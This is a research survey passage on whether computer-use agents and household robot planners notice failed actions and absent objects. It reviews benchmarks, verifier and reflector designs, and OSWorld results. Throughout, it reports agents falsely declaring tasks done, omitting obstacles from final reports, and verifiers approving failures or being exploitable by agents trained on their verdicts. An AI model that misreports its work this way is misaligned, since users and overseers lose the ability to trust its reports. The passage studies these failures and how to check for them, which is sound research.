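In 463 of the questions, the model gets three shuffled screenshots and has to put them in order. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to identify it as unrelated. The model is not told whether an unrelated screenshot is present, so a random guess is right about 8% of the time. The other 1,550 questions show the screen before and after a single action. The model has to name the type of action (click, drag, scroll, typed text or key command) and give its details, such as the coordinates.

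Pillai and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.6 Flash was best at ordering screenshots. It got 65.1% of the ordinary sequences right and 65.7% of those with an unrelated screenshot. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the unrelated screenshot 97.1% of the time in its best setting, but only 51.4% of its answers there were fully correct, with the other two screenshots also in order.

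For single actions, the team used the F1 score, which combines the share of real clicks that a model labels as clicks with the share of its "click" labels that are right. The best F1 was 0.96 for clicks and 0.76 for drags. Clicks made up 71% of the questions, so a model that always answered "click" would score 0.83 on clicks.

The scores for key commands matter more for the unsaved file, because people often save with a keyboard shortcut. The best F1 for key commands was 0.66, and no model recovered the exact keys more than 46.4% of the time, even though reviewers had kept only pairs from which a person could infer the action.

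The team also ran the ordering test with and without a description of the task. On average, the description raised the identification rate for unrelated screenshots by 6.9 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the ordinary sequences by 2.2 points. These differences are only about 7 of 105 questions and 8 of 358.

The detailed results give little support to one possible reading, that the description led models to expect a certain order of events and to follow it instead of the pictures. On sequences involving hidden state, such as saving a document and reopening it to check the edits, the description raised the scores of all eight models, by 0.5 to 9.0 points. On sequences that depended on using the right source, such as the latest version of a memo, it lowered all eight scores, by 0.8 to 10.4 points. The recordings also show people doing the tasks, so an expectation based on the description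 would often give the right order. A model that uses the description to recognize a screenshot from another task is making good use of its prior expectations.

The benchmark does not test whether a model would notice a failed action. The reviewers removed every before-and-after pair that did not clearly show the action's effect, and "nothing happened" was not a possible answer. A model could score perfectly and still output "done" after a click that missed. Testing whether a model reports what it expects instead of what is on the screen would require pairs in which the action failed and the screen did not change.

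In 38 to 46% of their wrong answers, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 repeated the order in which the screenshots were presented, and they gave the exact reverse in only 2 to 6%. This was a clearer sign that some answers did not depend on the pictures, because the team had shuffled the screenshots so that the presented order was no more likely to be right than any other. This default comes from the layout of the prompt, though, not from knowledge of how desktops usually behave.

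### Failures that start in the tools

A model that weighed all its evidence perfectly would still be wrong if its tools supplied false evidence. Shao and colleagues studied this problem in 40 open-source applications whose agents operate web pages, desktops or phones. They narrowed about 2,000 problem reports from users and developers to 208 candidates. They confirmed 56 defects from closed reports by examining the discussions and linked code changes, and another 43 from open reports by reconstructing 62 tasks and running each one 20 times. They then looked for the same mistakes in the other applications and reproduced each match, which brought the total to 335 failures.

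| Stage of the loop | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the screen | 88 | 26.3% |
| Reasoning and planning | 104 | 31.0% |
| Carrying out the action | 82 | 24.5% |
| Reporting the result | 61 | 18.2% |

The 88 observation failures include what Shao and colleagues call fake success, in which the software accepts that a task is complete without evidence of the new state. The unwritten file in gemini-browser is one example. In another, a browser agent reported that it had switched a setting in the interface when nothing had changed. Shao and colleagues group fake success with actions on targets that do not exist, such as when the phone agent AppAgent tried to tap item 70 on a screen with 66 items. They count about 35 failures of the two kinds combined, in 13 applications, and give no separate count for fake success.

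This study cannot show how many false reports come from the tools and how many from the model, because the team confirmed a failure only when the evidence pointed to a mistake in the tool layer. Of the 335 confirmed failures, 26.3% came from evidence that was missing, wrong or out of date, and 18.2% from feedback that no longer matched the screen or the available resources. Together they account for 149 failures, or 44.5%.

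Only about 11 of the 61 feedback failures came from a tool reporting or capturing a result too early. In most of the others, the agent kept treating a lost connection, closed window or crashed program as working. These are counts of defects in code, so the most common defects may not be the ones that spoil the most runs. A rare defect could spoil many runs if it affected a common action.

In the most common pattern, with about 80 failures in 26 applications, the software did not compare one screen with the next, so it could not detect that an action had no effect. For example, an agent for Windows kept typing into a field that had stopped responding. Comparing screens would also expose many missed clicks, regardless of what the model wrote about them.

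In 119 of the 335 failures, the software behaved wrongly without crashing, stopping on an error or showing an error message. Shao and colleagues also wrote a program that searches an application's code for missing checks. On 20 other applications, it found 86 of 112 known defects and raised 64 false alarms.

### How unnoticed failures add up

A small rate of unnoticed failure matters more in a long task. Suppose that 2% of an agent's steps fail without the agent noticing, and that the failures are independent. The chance that a 50-step task contains at least one is

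1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. For 30 steps it is 45%, and for 318 steps it is 99.8%, with more than six unnoticed failures on average.

Checking at the right moments makes unnoticed failures much less likely. In the earlier example, 3% of clicks failed and an agent that always output "done" overlooked all of them. Over 50 clicks, that agent has a 78% chance of missing at least one failure. If it opened the folder whenever the expected dialog was missing, it would overlook only 3 failures in 2,000 clicks. Its chance of missing a failure over 50 clicks would fall to about 7%, with about four extra checks.

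Real failures are unlikely to be independent. One badly designed application may cause most of them, and an early failure can cause later ones. This clustering lowers the chance that a given task is affected. If half of all tasks had a 4% failure rate per step and the other half had none, the average would still be 2%, but only 44% of 50-step tasks would contain an unnoticed failure. Those tasks would have more failures each, on average, than if failures were independent.

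An unnoticed failure doesn't always ruin the result. An agent may click Save twice, or the lost step may not matter. The calculation gives the chance of at least one false belief about the computer, which is higher than the chance of a failed task.

### Scores on short and long tasks

Scores on OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0 show how agents perform as tasks get longer. Both benchmarks test agents on real desktop software and check the final state of the computer. Tasks in the original OSWorld take about 30 steps. XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, after fixing more than 300 reported problems in the original. At release, the best system completed about 61% of the tasks, and the lab put human performance at about 72%. By August 2026, the best agent had reached 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

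These scores imply that the rate of fatal unnoticed failures on short tasks is below 2% per step. If each step had the same independent chance of ruining the task, an agent that completed 86% of 30-step tasks would have a fatal error rate of about 0.5% per step from all causes.

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim across a web portal, an email account and a bank's website. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) reports that a task takes a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The strict score counts a task only if every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses the strict score in its chart.

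Newer results come mostly from companies, since the official leaderboard had not changed since June when Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) appeared in September. Steel, which maintains another list of published scores, gives both measures for several agents:

| Agent | Who ran the test | Whole tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
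| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for the Fable 5.1 run, and Snorkel AI helped create the benchmark. Partial scores have continued to rise. On the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, a later version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists partial scores of 89.3% for that model, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It gives no figures for whole tasks.

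Based on Steel's figures, the tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 did not complete still had an average partial score of about 62%. Much of the work in such a task is correct, which makes a false "done" harder to spot for anyone who relies on the agent's final report.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, which corresponds to a fatal error rate of about 0.6% per step over 30 steps. It completed 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which reports more than 250 steps per task for its strongest setting. Over 250 steps, a 20.6% completion rate again corresponds to about 0.6% per step. This rough comparison suggests that task length alone could explain the drop. The match may be a coincidence, because the longer tasks are also harder in other ways. Some hide necessary information in old records, and in others a new message changes the task while the agent is working.

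These rates include every kind of fatal error, so they don't show how many tasks failed because an agent wrongly believed an action had worked. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agents handled individual actions well but lost track of requirements, guessed instead of asking the user and skipped verification, which suggests that missed clicks were not the main cause of failure. The agents used less than 7% of their budget to find and repair their own errors. GPT-5.5 did no better with more steps, completing 13% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500.

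## How agents check the effect of an action

An agent can recover from a missed click if it notices the miss. An action-effect check compares the state after an action with the effect that the agent intended. As an algorithm, it has four steps:

1. Before acting, write down the expected effect, such as "a Save dialog opens".
2. Carry out the action.
3. Observe the new state and compare it with the old state and the expected effect.
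4. If the effect occurred, continue. If it did not, retry or try another way, and after a few failed attempts stop and report the failure.

A model has to write down what it expects an action to do before it sees the new screenshot, because otherwise it can fit the expectation to whatever the screen shows.

### How the expectation gets into the check

In step 3, a model describes an image, so a strong prior can distort the check just as it distorts the original report. The model has just written that a dialog should open, so it may report one that isn't in the screenshot.

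A check is less useful if the model often sees what it expects, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Of the earlier 2,000 clicks, 1,940 succeed and 60 fail. Suppose a careful check flags 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the successes. It catches 54 failures, and a click that passes has a 99.7% chance of having worked, up from 97% without a check. If the model's expectations lead it to flag only 20% of the failures, it misses 48 of them, and a click that passes has only a 97.5% chance of having worked. But in both cases the agent records that it verified the click, and anyone who reads the record will probably give both entries the same weight.

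### Training an agent to predict and verify

In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) built the check into the output of their agent, VeriGUI. At each step, VeriGUI writes its reasoning, a verdict on its previous action (SUCCESS or NO_CHANGE), the next action, and the effect it expects from that action. At the following step, it bases its verdict on whether the new screen matches the expected effect.

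The team, mostly at the Chinese company Baidu, trained VeriGUI on recordings of phone use. To create failures, they paired an unchanged screenshot with a history in which the agent had already acted. The right answer was NO_CHANGE, followed by a corrected action. These failures made up 30% of the training examples.

A second stage used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn more reward. A correct verdict earned 1 point, a false alarm cost 0.5, and a claim of success on an unchanged screen cost 2. If the model puts the probability of success at *p*, its expected reward from the verdict is

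SUCCESS: *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2

NO_CHANGE: (1 − *p*) − 0.5*p* = 1 − 1.5*p*

SUCCESS has the higher expected reward only when *p* is above 2/3. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 1/2. In the Save example, the missing dialog should lower the model's confidence to 63%, so a model that weighs the screen correctly would output NO_CHANGE under this reward.

The share of failures in the training data matters as well as the penalty. With 30% failures, a model that always outputs SUCCESS averages 0.1 points per verdict, compared with 1 for a perfect model. With only 3% failures, it would average 0.91 and gain little by checking the screen.

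Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents could recover from a failed action by giving them an unchanged screen and a history in which the action had supposedly happened. The 7-billion-parameter VeriGUI chose a correct recovery action 52.5% of the time, compared with 34.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from. VeriGUI repeated the failed action 15.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 23.5%. Recovery also depends on clicking in the right place, so it is an imperfect measure of checking. GPT-5.1 repeated the failed action least often (11.0%) but recovered only 21.9% of the time. Neither rate shows how often a model labeled an unchanged screen a success.

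In tests on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version, training only on successful steps, which gave the agent no examples of what to do when an action fails, lowered the recovery rate from 35.0% to 29.7%. Adding the artificial failures raised it to 45.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.1%. Similarly, in the earlier result on mirages, further training on valid images alone made a model more likely to invent answers about unsuitable ones.

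VeriGUI-7B also outperformed its base model in live environments without artificial failures, completing 59.7% of tasks on the web benchmark MiniWoB++ (against 47.0%) and 25.1% on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld (against 14.9%). Zhang and colleagues credit a general habit of self-checking. But the training also made the agent better at choosing ordinary actions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from checking. The artificial failures all left the screen unchanged, so the agent never trained on a click that opened the wrong page or an application that crashed, and its two verdicts don't include one for either case.

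### Marking what changed before the model judges

Many desktop agents use a separate model call, often called a reflector, to check whether an action worked. The reflector receives screenshots from before and after the action and a description of the action's purpose. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined 223 failed runs of such an agent on OSWorld-Verified and traced 61 of them to a wrong verdict from the reflector. In 43 of the 61, the reflector had misidentified what changed on the screen.

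Their alternative splits the check into stages. Ordinary image processing compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel, draws numbered boxes around the regions that changed and circles the point of the click. A vision-language model then describes the change in each box and discards irrelevant changes, such as the taskbar clock advancing by a minute. Its input includes the coordinates of the click but not the purpose of the action. A second call then receives that purpose and judges whether the remaining changes fulfill it.

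The team removed parts of this design in turn, using the model GUI-Owl-32B on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks.

| Version of the check | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One-step verdict from plain screenshots | 37.9% |
| One-step verdict with changed regions marked | 38.1% |
| Changes described first, no regions marked | 42.1% |
| Regions marked and changes described, with the purpose of the action known throughout | 43.5% |
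| Full method | 44.8% |
| Full method, but final verdict from the descriptions alone, without screenshots | 34.3% |

Most of the improvement came from making the model describe the changes before judging them. The boxes helped only when combined with that step. Telling the model the purpose of the action while it described the changes lowered its score by 1.4 percentage points, or about five tasks. The effect is small, but larger than the variation of about 0.2 points in the model's overall score between repeated runs. It is the most direct evidence here that knowing an action's purpose can distort what a model reports about the screen.

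Across four models, the full method raised the average completion rate from 42.1% to 48.0% on OSWorld-Verified and by about 5 percentage points on a benchmark of Windows tasks. For GUI-Owl-32B, the share of correct verdicts rose from 80.4% to 87.5%.

The method still has no good way to check actions that leave no visible trace. The prompt for the final verdict states that a correct click sometimes changes nothing on the screen, as when someone picks a color before drawing, and that the model "can assume the action was successful" in such cases. This is sensible for the color, but a save command that never reached the application also leaves the screen unchanged, and the instruction could lead the model to judge the save successful. The prompt also instructs the model to trust the written description over the screenshots if they conflict, so a mistake in the description is likely to go uncorrected.

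### Judging a whole run

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still leave out part of the task, so other systems judge the whole run. They do this mainly to produce training signals for agents.

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among four roles, and the same model fills all four in the main tests. The first role picks the milestones that the task requires, such as "the camera preview is open", and states what the screen should show at each. The second checks each milestone against the screenshots from before and after the relevant step. The third looks for missing milestones and weak evidence, and can send the work back. The fourth gives a verdict on the run.

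OS-Themis was tested on 1,409 recorded runs from phones, websites and three desktop operating systems, about half of them successful. Averaged over eight models, its verdicts on whether a run had succeeded were right 81.6% of the time. ZeroGUI, a simpler method that in this test judged a run from its last two screenshots, was right 73.9% of the time. Using OS-Themis verdicts as the training reward raised a small model's score on AndroidWorld from 45.3% to 55.6%.

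With its best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, OS-Themis approved 82.3% of the successful runs, and 92.8% of the runs it approved were real successes. These figures imply that it approved about 6% of the failed runs. Wrong approvals make up a larger share of all approvals when more runs fail. If an agent completes about 20% of its tasks, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on OSWorld 2.0, and the error rates stay the same, nearly a quarter of the approved runs would be failures.

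When the team removed the explicit statement of what each milestone should look like, the approval rate for failed runs rose to about 16%. This fits with Ma and colleagues' finding if describing and judging are separate tasks. Knowing the expected effect seems to help a model judge whether the evidence is sufficient, but to hurt it while it is gathering that evidence.

### Checks that bypass the screen

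Comparing screenshots cannot confirm a save if the saved and unsaved documents look alike, so the agent has to reopen the file, list the folder or query the application.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built VAGEN, a verifier that gathers more evidence when it needs to. It starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the run. If these are not enough to judge the result, it looks up earlier screenshots. If the result is still unclear, it runs shell commands or Python code, or operates the computer itself. For example, it can open a shop's order page to check whether an agent bought a book.

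Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the verifier for two agents on OSWorld-Verified. Compared with human judgments, VAGEN was right about 92.9% of the runs by an agent that also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the best method that relied on recorded screenshots and actions alone got 84.7%. For the weaker agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the figures were 93.4% and 86.7%. The direct checks contributed much of this. When the team took away the tools for probing the computer, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. (These two figures are lower because they use the benchmark's own scripts as the standard, and the scripts sometimes reject correct results.)

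Agents that work through the screen often leave such checks out. *GUI vs. CLI*, published in June 2026, tested graphical and command-line agents on the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same starting states and final tests. The best graphical agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%, which rose to 69.3% after the researchers used the requirements of the final tests to repair its commands.

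The agents described earlier that declared success without confirming the saved state were graphical agents. The researchers attributed 61.3% of 80 failed GPT-5.4 runs to workflow mistakes and 38.7% to failures to find the right control. They counted each unverified success under whichever of these errors accompanied it, so the study gives no separate rate for false claims of completion.

The agents checked their work differently partly because the rules let command-line agents inspect files through the shell but limited graphical agents to looking through the applications' windows. With typed commands, an agent could still follow the prescribed steps and produce the wrong file, and some commands behaved differently from their documentation.

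On 176 of the tasks, the researchers also gave GPT-5.4 detailed instructions, including when to save and which dialogs to confirm. The model finished faster, but its completion rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. Knowing to save a file does not help an agent much if it does not check that the save worked.

Direct checks become more important when an agent will reuse its own work. EchoPath (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) records successful runs so that the agent can replay them later, which cut median token use on repeated tasks by more than 90%. It stores a run only after the output file or result passes an external test. Without that test, the agent could store a failed run that it had reported as done, and repeat the failure every time it replayed the run.

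### Prompts and final messages

Developers can also ask for the check in the prompt. Anthropic's computer-use documentation suggests wording that tells Claude to take a screenshot after each step, evaluate whether the step achieved the right outcome, and move on only once it has. This is easy to do and needs no training. But the model that took the action also judges the result, with the action's purpose still in its context, and a screenshot may not show whether a file was saved to disk.

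A reliable check is not enough if the agent leaves the result out of its final message. OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as good at communicating transparently. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

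According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026), early testers reported that the models declared tasks finished too early and got stuck in unproductive loops. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledged that the user experience needed work. The reports include no rates, and some may describe a version that the public never used.

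OpenAI's finding does not show whether the models misperceived the obstacle or misreported it, because the same message could have several causes. The model may never have detected that the file was missing. It may have detected this, worked around it, and treated it as too minor to mention. The error may have dropped out of its context before it wrote the summary. Or the model may have followed the usual form of a report on finished work, which rarely mentions obstacles.

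At least some of the omissions were probably failures of reporting, since the extra instructions worked and an instruction to report obstacles cannot give a model information it never had. However, the instructions may also have led the models to look more carefully for obstacles. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to check whether the missing file appears in the model's working notes but not in its final message.

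### The costs of checking

Checking takes time, but it also saves some by cutting failed attempts short. The 3-billion-parameter VeriGUI wrote about 45% more text per step than its base model, but its runs took only 26% longer. Marking changed regions increased the time per task on OSWorld-Verified by 15.8%, even though the agents needed 11.5% fewer steps. VAGEN adds more overhead, using an average of 17.4 steps to verify runs that had taken the Claude agent 28.5 steps, so it is better suited to checking a finished task than to checking every click.

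False alarms are also a problem, and they are common when most actions work. In the invented example of 2,000 clicks, the careful check raised 54 correct alarms and 39 false ones. Opening the same folder twice is harmless, but retrying a payment that was wrongly judged to have failed may charge the customer again. The reward for VeriGUI penalizes a false claim of success four times as much as a false alarm, which is the wrong way round for payments. With the two penalties swapped, the model should output SUCCESS whenever its estimated probability of success is above 1/3 instead of 2/3. When the agent is unsure, it is better to check the order history, which shows whether the payment went through, than to retry.

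The third drawback is that a verifier that shares the agent's expectations may approve its mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that models playing different roles can reinforce biases from their shared training, and that an agent trained on the verifier's verdicts could learn to exploit its errors. The agent's own text can also reach the verifier. VAGEN removes the agent's plans from the summary of a run but keeps its descriptions of the screen, so a sentence such as "the file is now saved" could remain in the summary.

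Results from Cui and colleagues may show such an effect. Going by their published accuracy figures, the Claude verifier approved about 11% of the Claude agent's failed runs but only about 5% of UI-TARS's. Shared expectations could explain this difference, but so could the tendency of a stronger agent's failures to be closer to success and harder to spot. The comparison is also based on only about 14 wrong approvals for one agent and 13 for the other. Testing a verifier from a different developer on the same failed runs would help to tell the two explanations apart.

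## Robot planners and navigators that assume objects and room layouts

Many household robots use a language model to decide what to do and separate software to move the wheels and arms. The language model can write a plan that requires an object the home does not contain, or send the robot to search for an item where other people would keep it.

### From camera image to plan

The planner that Chakraborty and colleagues studied uses a perception module to turn the camera image into a text list of objects. Each entry also gives the object's possible states, such as a lamp that is off and could be on. From this list and the user's instruction, a language model writes goals in a formal notation. A goal either assigns a state to an object (the washing machine is on) or relates two objects (the soap is inside the washing machine). Other software then turns the goals into actions and movements.

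An object that isn't there can get into a robot's plan in three ways. The perception module may include it in the description of the scene. *VISOR* (2026), a paper on a navigation system, gives an example in which the model labeled part of a living room "kitchen", which would give a planner reason to expect a stove. The language model may also add an object to the goals because the task normally needs it, such as a washing machine for washing clothes. Or the instruction may name the missing object, and the model may copy it into the plan.

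The description can also leave out objects that are there. In *ECHO*, Sun, Achey and colleagues (2026) mapped scanned homes from camera images with standard vision models. Only 57% of the surfaces where a person could put something appeared in the map, and only 23% had an acceptable label. A planner that treats its object list as incomplete will therefore often be correct.

### Instructions that do not fit the scene

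Chakraborty and colleagues took household tasks from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and made 2,574 prompts in which the task and the scene did not match. They used four kinds of mismatch:

- **Distractor:** the instruction mentions an irrelevant object that is not in the scene, as in a request to shelve some books without bumping into the printer.
- **Missing object:** the list lacks something that the task requires.
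- **Renamed objects:** the list uses synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket".
- **Contradiction:** the list comes from an unrelated scene and contains none of the objects that the task requires.

They gave these prompts to 12 language models and measured

share of mentions = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

The table shows this share, in percent, for five of the models. All columns except the last are for VirtualHome.

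| Model | Original prompts | Distractor | Missing object | Renamed objects | Contradiction | Contradiction (BEHAVIOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 | 31.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 | 12.6 |

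The figures for renamed objects differ from the rest because they count a plan that calls the pail a bucket as mentioning an absent object, even though the planner is not wrong about what is in the room. The different name could still confuse software that matches names exactly.

The share also depends on the length of the plan. One absent object is half of the objects mentioned in a plan that names two, and a sixth in a plan that names six. The researchers therefore also counted how many of the absent objects appeared in the plans. In the contradiction scenes, Llama-3.3-70B mentioned 60.1% of the absent objects in VirtualHome and 12.8% in BEHAVIOR. It did much worse in VirtualHome by this measure, but slightly worse in BEHAVIOR by share of mentions.

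Gemini 2.5 Flash did far worse than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Switching off its reasoning mode cut its error rate in the VirtualHome contradiction scenes from 36.0% to 18.4%. The written reasoning of two smaller models suggests how extra reasoning could do harm. In one case, the model wrote that the washing machine was not on the list, assumed the task implied one, and added it to the goals. That guess would be sensible if the list came from an unreliable camera system, but this list was complete, and the plan treated the guess as fact.

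A plan can mention only real objects and still be wrong. One planner was told to turn on a washing machine in a scene that had a shower but no washing machine, and it set the goal of turning on the shower. Another was told to pick up and stroke a cat. It noted that there was no cat and set the goal of picking up some trousers. Both plans would score 0% on the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the scene.

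In the contradiction scenes, the models should have produced no plan. Among the VirtualHome responses that mentioned no absent object, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused or returned an empty plan 73.7% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66.4% and Llama-3.3-70B 19.0%. When the list lacked only some of the required objects, none of the five larger models in this comparison refused or returned an empty plan more than about 20% of the time.

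When Llama-3-8B was told which objects in its plan were absent and asked to try again, it stopped mentioning distractors. In the contradiction scenes, it still mentioned 25.4% of the absent objects, down from 66.5%. This kind of feedback also requires another part of the system to supply information about what the room contains.

Most of these planners read a text list and no images, so the results show that expectations can override stated facts, but not whether they can override what a camera shows. The one test with images covered three small open models and only the distractor prompts in VirtualHome. The models mentioned 32 to 47% of the distractors when given only the image, 30 to 41% with only the list, and 24 to 36% with both. The models are also old, and no robot, real or simulated, carried out the plans.

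### Newer planners with real images

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets, paired with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Some instructions were ambiguous or physically impossible, and 1,250 asked for an object that was not in the picture, such as a rubber duck. The table shows how often each model withheld action when asked for an absent object.

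| Model | Withheld action |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% |

Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot actions, did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models did worse when the object was already in the requested state, such as when they were told to turn off a monitor that was already off. GPT-5.4 took no action on 3.6% of these instructions, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, took no action on 28.5%.

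The comparison between models is not entirely fair, because the researchers used descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to determine which objects were absent. If Claude overlooked a mug, the benchmark would count the mug as absent and penalize any model that saw it. Claude would probably overlook the mug again and get credit for not acting.

GPT-5.4 Mini did worse with more reasoning, as Gemini 2.5 Flash had in the earlier study. The share of requests for absent objects on which it withheld action fell from 12.7% with no reasoning to 4.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may lead a model to devise a workaround instead of stopping when it should.

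The standard prompt told the model to respond as a robot attempting the task and did not mention that it could decline. When the researchers added that declining was valid and listed when to do it, the rate of declining across all kinds of instruction rose from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that the models act by default, since changing the prompt cannot improve their vision. But every instruction in this test was one to decline, so a model that always declined would score 100%. Training models to decline questions about missing images, as described earlier, also made them decline valid questions, and this test could not detect that side effect.

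### Looking where things usually are

A robot searching for an object in an unfamiliar home has to choose where to look first. Many systems build a map as the robot moves and list its frontiers, the places where explored floor meets unexplored space. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (Miura, 2026) describes how a language model then scores each frontier by how strongly the object is associated with the type of room or the other objects nearby, and the system uses the scores to choose where to go. For example, a robot looking for a toilet will head for a doorway with a sink behind it.

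A simple example shows how much this saves. Suppose a home has five rooms and the object is in the expected room 80% of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to be in any of the other four. A robot that searches in random order looks through three rooms on average. A robot that starts with the expected room looks through

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2.5) = 1.5

In an unusual home, where the object is never in the expected room, the second robot looks through 3.5 rooms on average, only half a room more than the random searcher. A wrong expectation adds little searching if the robot moves on after searching the expected room thoroughly once, but much more if it keeps going back there.

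Assumptions about where objects are help most with objects that nearly every home keeps in the same place. *3DGSNav* (2026), which describes another search system, reports almost no reasoning failures on televisions, beds and toilets. Most of the failures were on objects such as plants, which can be anywhere. The agent also tended not to return to areas it had explored, even when the evidence for returning was about as strong as the evidence for going on.

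Language models have learned more about which room an object belongs in than about where it stands in that room. Miura had Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B generate room layouts and compared them with real ones. The kinds of objects and the room sizes suited the type of room, but the objects' distances from the walls did not vary between room types as they do in real homes. When scoring existing layouts, the models rated a version with all the furniture piled near the center as more probable than the real layout in most of the scanned rooms. Using the generated layouts to guide a search reduced the area searched by 1.5 to 7.7% of the room, compared with treating every spot as equally likely. Using a simple count of object positions in real rooms reduced it roughly three to ten times as much.

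### Homes that do not follow the pattern

*User-Centric Object Navigation* (Wang, Zhu and Dong, 2026) tests search agents in simulated homes where residents' habits determine where things are. GPT-4 generated about 22,600 habits, such as leaving the coffee jar beside the kettle, and the researchers moved objects in 22 homes to match. An agent using GPT-4 found its target 25.1% of the time without information about the habits and 30.6% of the time when given the relevant ones. With the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 20.2% to 28.2%. These agents had perfect object labels, so poor vision does not explain the failures.

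Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the unusual placements, but they did not run the same searches with the objects in ordinary places. The test also has 489 kinds of object, far more than most such tests, which could explain some of the difficulty. The gain from the habits is better evidence because the homes and targets were the same.

The team also tried a four-legged robot in real rooms. In one trial the target was a book at the foot of a bed. When told that the resident liked to read before sleeping, the robot went to the bedroom and found it. Without that information, the language model rated a living room more likely than a kitchen to contain books, and the robot circled the living room several times without finding the book. This is a single case, but it shows the time-consuming kind of error in the five-room example.

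A short description of a resident can help a model locate an object much more than the object's name does. The *ECHO* dataset contains 3,805 simulated episodes in which a person carries an object through a home, and the task is to predict where it will end up. In one, a man spoons coffee from a can beside his keyboard, and the can ends up on a desk in the bedroom. Given only the object's name, a language model picked the right room about 20% of the time. Adding a sentence about the resident's routine raised this to about 59%. Sun and colleagues deliberately included many unusual destinations, so object names would help more in an average home. Some of the sentences also named the room or piece of furniture, but even with the least direct ones the model was right 51% of the time.

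### Landmarks that never appear

Robots that follow route instructions also have to deal with landmarks they cannot find. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) classifies four of 18 failed runs by navigation agents as runaway searches, in which the agent widened its search instead of questioning an earlier decision. One agent followed a red carpet through six rooms without scanning the early ones, where its goal was. At step 107 it wrote that it might have gone too far, but it kept going and stopped at the wrong fire extinguisher, 34 meters away.

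*VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote navigation instructions to ask for a plausible object that was not in the specified room, such as a plate in a kitchen that had none. It mixed these with an equal number of the original instructions. The agent had to reach the room, look around, and report the object as found or not found.

The best system, the team's own running GPT-4o, reached the right room 62.6% of the time and both reached it and answered correctly 41.4% of the time, so it was right in about 66% of the cases in which it reached the room. The other systems were right in between 47% and 66% of such cases, and a coin toss would be right in about 50%. The models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so newer agents may do better.

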